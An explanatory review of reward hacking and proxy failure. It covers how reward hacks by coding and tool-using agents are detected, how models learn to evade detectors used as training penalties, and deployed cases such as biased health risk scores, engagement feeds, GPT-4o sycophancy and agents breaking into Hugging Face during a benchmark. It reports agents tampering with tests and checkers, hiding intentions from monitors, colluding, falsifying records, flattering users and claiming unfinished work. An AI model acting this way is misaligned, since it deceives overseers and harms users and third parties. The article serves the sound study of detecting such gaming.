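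The four strongest judges in the table were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets of multi-turn tool use, MALT and TRACE. Most of the loss came from missed hacks, since their sensitivity fell by 25 to 28 points. GPT-5 Nano, the weakest judge overall, was 9.4 points more accurate on these datasets. The stronger judges' losses are worrying because deployed agents use tools, but it isn't clear that tool use is the cause. The two datasets also differ from the others in length, in the kinds of hack they contain and in how people checked the labels, and a dataset with more labelling mistakes would look harder regardless of how well the judge performed.

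Accuracy also varied with the kind of hack. The four strongest judges were right on at least 98% of cases involving tampering with the code that computes the reward. They were right on only 54% to 72% of cases where the agent interfered with the test environment, such as by changing a time limit, though there were at most 43 such cases.

### Detectors on unfamiliar data

A judge trained on known examples of gaming may not recognise new kinds. Quan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on five of the six datasets and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each dataset. Training raised the average AUROC from 0.859 to 0.895. On one dataset it rose from 0.745 to 0.984, but on another, which consists of short tasks with an easily gamed scoring rule, it fell from 0.869 to 0.729. Training also made the model much more confident in some of its wrong answers.

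Changing the format lowered scores more. Quan and colleagues trained one version on free-form responses, and it scored 0.997 on new examples of the same type but 0.445 on multiple-choice questions about gaming. Another version, trained on the multiple-choice questions, scored 0.999 on those and 0.492 on free-form responses. Near-perfect results on familiar data are therefore weak evidence that a detector has learned to recognise gaming in general.

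Detectors can also miss gaming because of how their training data was labelled. Jiang and colleagues built detectors for coding agents and trained some of them with labels that marked only successful exploits, so a run counted as clean if the agent deleted one failing test but another still failed. On problems where agents could edit the tests, these detectors ranked shortcut attempts above honest runs on the same problem only 13% to 65% of the time, and most of them treated an attempt as less suspicious than honest work. When the labels covered every attempt, the figure rose to between 96% and 99.8%.

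### What a transcript leaves out

Adding a second judge can reduce false alarms, but judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit. If two detectors with the error rates in the 1% example made independent mistakes, requiring both to agree would leave 81 correct alarms and only 12 false ones. The two judges that Prasad and colleagues used on BAITBENCH agreed on 93.6% of runs. People labelled a small set of runs by hand, and on 23 clear cases where the judges agreed, the people disagreed with both of them five times. That sample was not representative, so it can't be used to estimate the judges' overall accuracy, but it shows that agreement between the judges doesn't prove they are right.

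Some shared mistakes come from what the judges read. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It tried to tamper with the stored build files, gave up, and then submitted a file with a setting that turned off the proof checker's central test. Only the second trick affected the score. To establish that, an investigator needs the testing system's records of what the grader received and where the score came from.

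Without such records, a judge that saw only the transcript and the final result was 36% accurate, which is worse than chance. It missed 65% of the gamed runs and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the others. Zheng and colleagues' full system, which had the records, was 96% accurate. That figure excludes the 18 of 144 runs on which the system gave no verdict. Counting those as failures would lower it to 84%.

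The 36% doesn't contradict the 93% that Quan and colleagues found, because Zheng and colleagues chose tasks that nobody could settle without evidence from the run itself. Their system works only with benchmarks converted to its own format, and a full check costs $5 to $10 a run.

### Comparing runs side by side

A reward hack may be easier to recognise next to runs that don't use it. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian tested this in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (January 2026), which introduced TRACE, one of the two tool-use datasets in RH-Detect. TRACE has 517 coding conversations, 249 of them without hacks, and covers 54 kinds of hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations, with instructions to make the hacks subtle, and three software engineers checked them.

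The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it saw one conversation at a time and 63% when it saw them in groups. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of hacks a judge catches with the share of its flags that are correct, averaged with the same calculation for clean runs. A judge that caught only a tenth of TRACE's hacks but raised no false alarms would still score about 43%. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved much like this, missing most hacks but flagging only real ones. Its score also rose the most, by 34 points, when judges saw conversations in groups of ten.

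Most of the benefit came from going from one conversation to five, and going from five to ten added less. The judges also identified the type of hack better when more of the group was clean, and did best when 90% was. This suits settings where gaming is rare better than it suits training, where a successful trick spreads until most attempts use it.

The judges often wrongly cleared a run because the user in the conversation had accepted the result, or because the agent had been open about its poor solution. They were much better at naming hacks that involved tampering with tests than hacks that depended on context, such as using leaked information. The judges in this study are about a year old, and Quan and colleagues mostly used cheap ones, so the best current models may do better on both benchmarks.

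### When the detector becomes part of the reward

A developer who can detect gaming will want to penalise it during training. The penalty makes the detector's score part of what training maximises, so the detector becomes another proxy. Pan and colleagues warned in 2022 that such detectors would have to keep working when systems are optimised against them.

Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing a test and loses 1 if the detector flags the run. The detector catches 95% of plain hacks but only 20% of hacks that come with a reassuring explanation. At first, one hack in twenty has an explanation, so the detector catches 91% of all hacks. A plain hack then earns 0.05 points on average and an explained one earns 0.8. If honest attempts pass 40% of the time, they earn about 0.4, so training favours explained hacks over honest work. Once the model produces only explained hacks, the same detector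 catches just 20% of them.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that, for a small model, a detector's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked during training. Simulated detectors that made random mistakes did as well as or better than real detectors of equal or higher accuracy, because random mistakes give a model no pattern to learn. According to earlier work they cite, penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions without changing its behaviour.

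How well a penalty prevents cheating depends heavily on the kind of detector behind it. Jiang and colleagues trained a model to write code with a prompt that permitted shortcuts. Without a penalty, the model cheated in 82% to 91% of its passing solutions. A penalty from a detector based on word frequencies worked at first, but by step 240 the model had largely stopped writing comments in its code, the detector's AUROC had dropped from 0.96 to 0.14, and cheating had risen again to 46% of passing runs. A strong penalty from a detector based on the model's internal activity kept cheating at 1% to 5%.

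The size of the penalty mattered too. When the penalty was only half the reward for passing, a shortcut that the detector caught still earned more than an honest attempt that failed, and cheating stayed at 81%. These results come from small models and at most 360 training steps. Wong and colleagues found that a model can also learn to change its internal activity in ways that mislead a detector. None of their methods fully removed gaming without reducing performance.

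A developer can keep one detector out of training and use it only to check the result. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the internal-activity detector flagged 96% of the shortcuts that the model had learned to hide from the word-frequency detector. But the detector kept for checking should be of a different kind from the one used in training. When Wong and colleagues' model learned to fool one language-model judge, three other judges not used in its training also became much less accurate.

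### Matching the method to the goal

The right method depends on whether anyone can measure the goal itself, and when.

| Situation | Methods that fit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Goal measurable later, as with the result of a game | Compare earlier scores with the outcome, and use a hidden second test until then | The harm may come before the outcome, and a good outcome can hide a forbidden method |
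| Goal measurable on a sample, as when experts can check a few hundred answers | Check a random sample to estimate how common gaming is and to set a judge's threshold, then review what the judge flags | Rare gaming may not appear in the sample, and judges may fail on new kinds of task |
| Goal never measured directly | Consistency checks, trained opponents, planted shortcuts, comparison with other runs or a trusted policy | These can reveal errors or suspicious behaviour but can't show that a system is free of gaming |

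## Observations of deployed systems

Tests and detectors mostly find the failures that researchers thought to look for. Once a system is in use, its proxy can fail in ways that nobody planned to test, and harm real people. Studies of deployed systems can reveal harm on a larger scale than any laboratory experiment could. But investigators seldom know what would have happened with a different proxy, and if several things changed at once, they may be unable to tell whether the proxy caused the harm.

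### Predicted cost in place of medical need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. To enrol the patients who need care most, these health systems use software that predicts how much each patient will cost in the coming year. Cost is a sensible proxy because sicker patients need more care and insurers already record the bills. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) cites industry estimates that tools of this general kind score about 200 million people a year.

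"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" audited one of the most widely used tools for predicting patients' health risks, at a large academic hospital. The study had access to the tool's inputs, its scores and the quantity it predicted, which outsiders rarely see. It linked the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients to medical records and insurance claims, then compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same score.

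If the score measured need, Black and White patients with the same score would be equally ill. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

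The tool nevertheless predicted cost well for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, so checking the predictions only against the bills would have revealed little wrong. The bias arose because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. To explain this gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and childcare, and to worse relations between Black patients and the health system.

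A simulation of the effect on enrolment replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which real software would have to predict, so a practical repair would probably achieve less.

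The researchers then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model ranked highest.

| Quantity predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
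| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Because the models differed only in the proxy, this experiment is unusually strong evidence that the proxy caused the gap. Doctors made the final enrolment decisions for most patients but did little to correct the gap. Of those enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

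The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. Predicting a mixture of health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. That result comes from past records. Obermeyer and colleagues hoped the change would appear in a later version of the software, but had not measured its effect on anyone's care.

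Later work suggests that designers who have only the proxy to train on can partly correct for it by leaving out some inputs. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used a synthetic version of the hospital data to train two models to predict cost. One had 150 inputs, including past spending and demographic details, and the other had only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it enrolled more Black patients.

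Extra inputs can make a model worse because they may help predict the proxy for reasons unrelated to the goal. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one lives near a specialist clinic and spent twice as much last year. That patient will probably cost more again, so a model that uses past spending ranks them higher even though their need is the same. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that leaving out an input improves predictions of the goal if, with the other inputs held fixed, the input's correlations with the proxy and the goal have opposite signs. Checking this requires some knowledge of the goal, and they suggest measuring the goal for a small group of people.

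The same kind of proxy appears elsewhere in medicine. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) examined four models that predict whether patients will return to hospital, and judged that these models also measure use of care rather than need. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a statistic meant to flag such problems before deployment. The statistic differed between high-risk Black and White patients when the model predicted total cost, but not when it predicted chronic conditions.

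### Engagement in place of what users want

A social network's feed is supposed to show people posts they value. The network can't ask users about every post, so it ranks posts by predicted engagement. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, reposts and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared this proxy with what users said they wanted. The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. The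 table gives the average difference between the feeds in standard deviations.

| Measure | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
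| Happiness the reader feels | +0.12 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement feed made people spend more time on the platform. Yet users valued its tweets only slightly more, and they valued its political tweets less. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, so the exact figures may not hold for everyone.

As a possible repair, Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets (about 20) by whether the person had wanted to see them. The new feed contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed, but nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without an increase in tweets from the reader's own side. They simulated both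 repairs, and the engagement algorithm had already selected half of the available tweets, so a platform with millions of posts to choose from might get different results.

Users' stated preferences are also a proxy. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, describe them as standing in for what people would choose after careful thought. They also note that asking users about individual posts is tiring and that the answers are hard to apply to other posts. In their study, 20 young adults built feeds for an invented person and considered these feeds better than one designed for engagement. The researchers selected participants whose behaviour differed from their stated preferences, so the study can't show how common that difference is.

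If people regret much of what they click on, their considered answers are probably a better proxy than their clicks. But a feed that follows those answers too closely could show people only what they already agree with.

More recently, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values. According to Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them, because people often engage with what they disagree with. The team built a browser extension that re-ranks posts by the user's values, but Epstein warned that this too might do little more than echo personal tastes.

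Randomised experiments give better evidence about effects on users. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) describes an experiment that assigned nearly 5,000 people to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and shifted political opinions to the right, but switching back to the chronological feed had no comparable effect, so removing a proxy may not reverse its effects. Milli and colleagues cite earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect on hostility between political sides, so the result for X may not apply to other platforms.

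Researchers at Northwestern University ran a two-month experiment comparing an engagement feed and a chronological feed with a third that gave less weight to very frequent posters and toxic posts (Northwestern, 2026). The third feed is a promising fix because it reduced exposure to toxic content and people still enjoyed the platform.

### User ratings and an over-agreeable chatbot

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's goal was a helpful assistant, and its written guidelines for model behaviour explicitly discourage such flattery, known as *sycophancy*. The proxy was a weighted combination of reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI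 believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A change in weights can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while user ratings score them at 0.4 and 0.9. If ratings count for 20% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If they count for 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60. (These numbers are invented.)

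OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before release. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it based on that result. The trial was a weak check because, like the training, it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings produces more of it, and testing on those ratings makes it look like an improvement. Training experiments have a similar weakness when the trusted score shares the proxy's errors.

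OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday early use and user feedback had shown the company that something was wrong. Its account gives no figure for how much more sycophantic the model had become. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, which indicates the possible reach but not how many people received a harmful answer.

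OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good. Restoring the old version removed the faulty update, but it also reversed changes to memory and newer training data, so OpenAI couldn't tell from the rollback how much the ratings had contributed. Training the same update again without the ratings would have been a better test. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

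### Agents that attacked another company during a test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an AI agent can exploit real software flaws. The proxy for that ability was a score from an automated grader, which an agent could earn by retrieving a hidden piece of data. During the test, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July.

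METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did and why. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with access to more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged, and about 1,300 records of individual runs, which included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack.

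METR concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face incident were mainly trying to find out how the grader worked. They already had a way to produce the data they were supposed to retrieve, but they believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had included no such check. The Decoder's earlier article *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, published a week after OpenAI's disclosure, had said that the agents were after the benchmark's answers.

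Many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had tasks that errors in the benchmark made impossible. This fits the finding from behavioural tests that agents take more shortcuts when honest work is harder. However, this is not a controlled comparison, because METR's main data covered only agents that had joined in the communication. Some agents also ran experiments that helped the group but put their own task at risk, so not all of them were simply pursuing their own score.

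The evidence about motive is much better than in most incidents, because investigators could read the reasoning the agents wrote at the time. That reasoning may be incomplete, however, and METR had to rely on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, for much of the reading. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the run records that METR evaluated.

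METR did not examine how training had produced this behaviour or what OpenAI planned to do about it. Its report therefore supports the claim that the agents were trying to satisfy a grader, but can't establish whether training rewards caused this or whether any fix worked. Correcting the impossible tasks would remove one apparent trigger, but agents may still look for shortcuts on tasks that are hard but possible.

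### A collection of user complaints

Most failures of deployed agents are never investigated. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathers public complaints from GitHub (a site where programmers share code and report faults), the discussion sites Hacker News and LessWrong, and X. It converts them to a common format, and a language model assigns each one to one or more of fourteen categories. The published set of 3,607 reports excludes posts from X and any report the classifier labelled with confidence below 0.9.

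The goal in each case is whatever the user wanted, which their report may not fully state. The proxy is usually unknown, because users can't see how a developer trained the model. They notice a problem when, for example, an agent deletes a file or claims to have finished work it hasn't done. The classifier rated 121 reports (3.4%) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and 1,468 (40.7%) as involving no real damage. The collection includes no tests of repairs.

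Only 217 reports, or 6.0%, carry the label "reward hacking". Two closely related labels, "metric spoofing" and "test tampering", appear on 87 and 45 reports. A report can have several labels, so between 217 and 349 reports have at least one of the three. The project's write-up applies the term "reward hacking" to the whole collection, arguing that agents exceed their permissions because training rewarded finishing the task more than respecting safeguards. That may be true in many cases, but a complaint about a deleted file can't establish it, because the agent might have misread the instruction or the user might have accidentally given it too much access.

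The 6.0% is a share of complaints, so it does not measure how often agents game their tasks. Estimating that rate would require knowing how many tasks the agents attempted and how many failures went unreported. Suppose one product's agents game 1% of 100,000 tasks and its users report about one case in ten, which makes 100 reports. Another product's agents game 5% of 10,000 tasks, but its users report only about one case in fifty, which makes 10 reports. The second product has a tenth as many reports even though its agents game their tasks five times as often.

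The missing reports are also unlikely to be a random sample. Programmers use GitHub and Hacker News far more than other people do, and users are more likely to post about a dramatic loss than a small annoyance. A successful hack may go unreported because it looks like good work. The confidence cut-off may also remove ambiguous cases, which could include many of the subtler ones. The project describes its entries as reports, not verified events.

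A collection like this is more useful for finding problems to test. Its largest category, with 1,566 reports, is overeagerness, where an agent does more than the user wanted. Researchers who looked only for altered tests and copied answers would have missed most of these reports.

According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, including how training and deployment conditions led to them. Company logs could cover many failures that users never post about. To estimate how often incidents occur, a company would also have to count all its agents' runs and check a random sample for unnoticed gaming.
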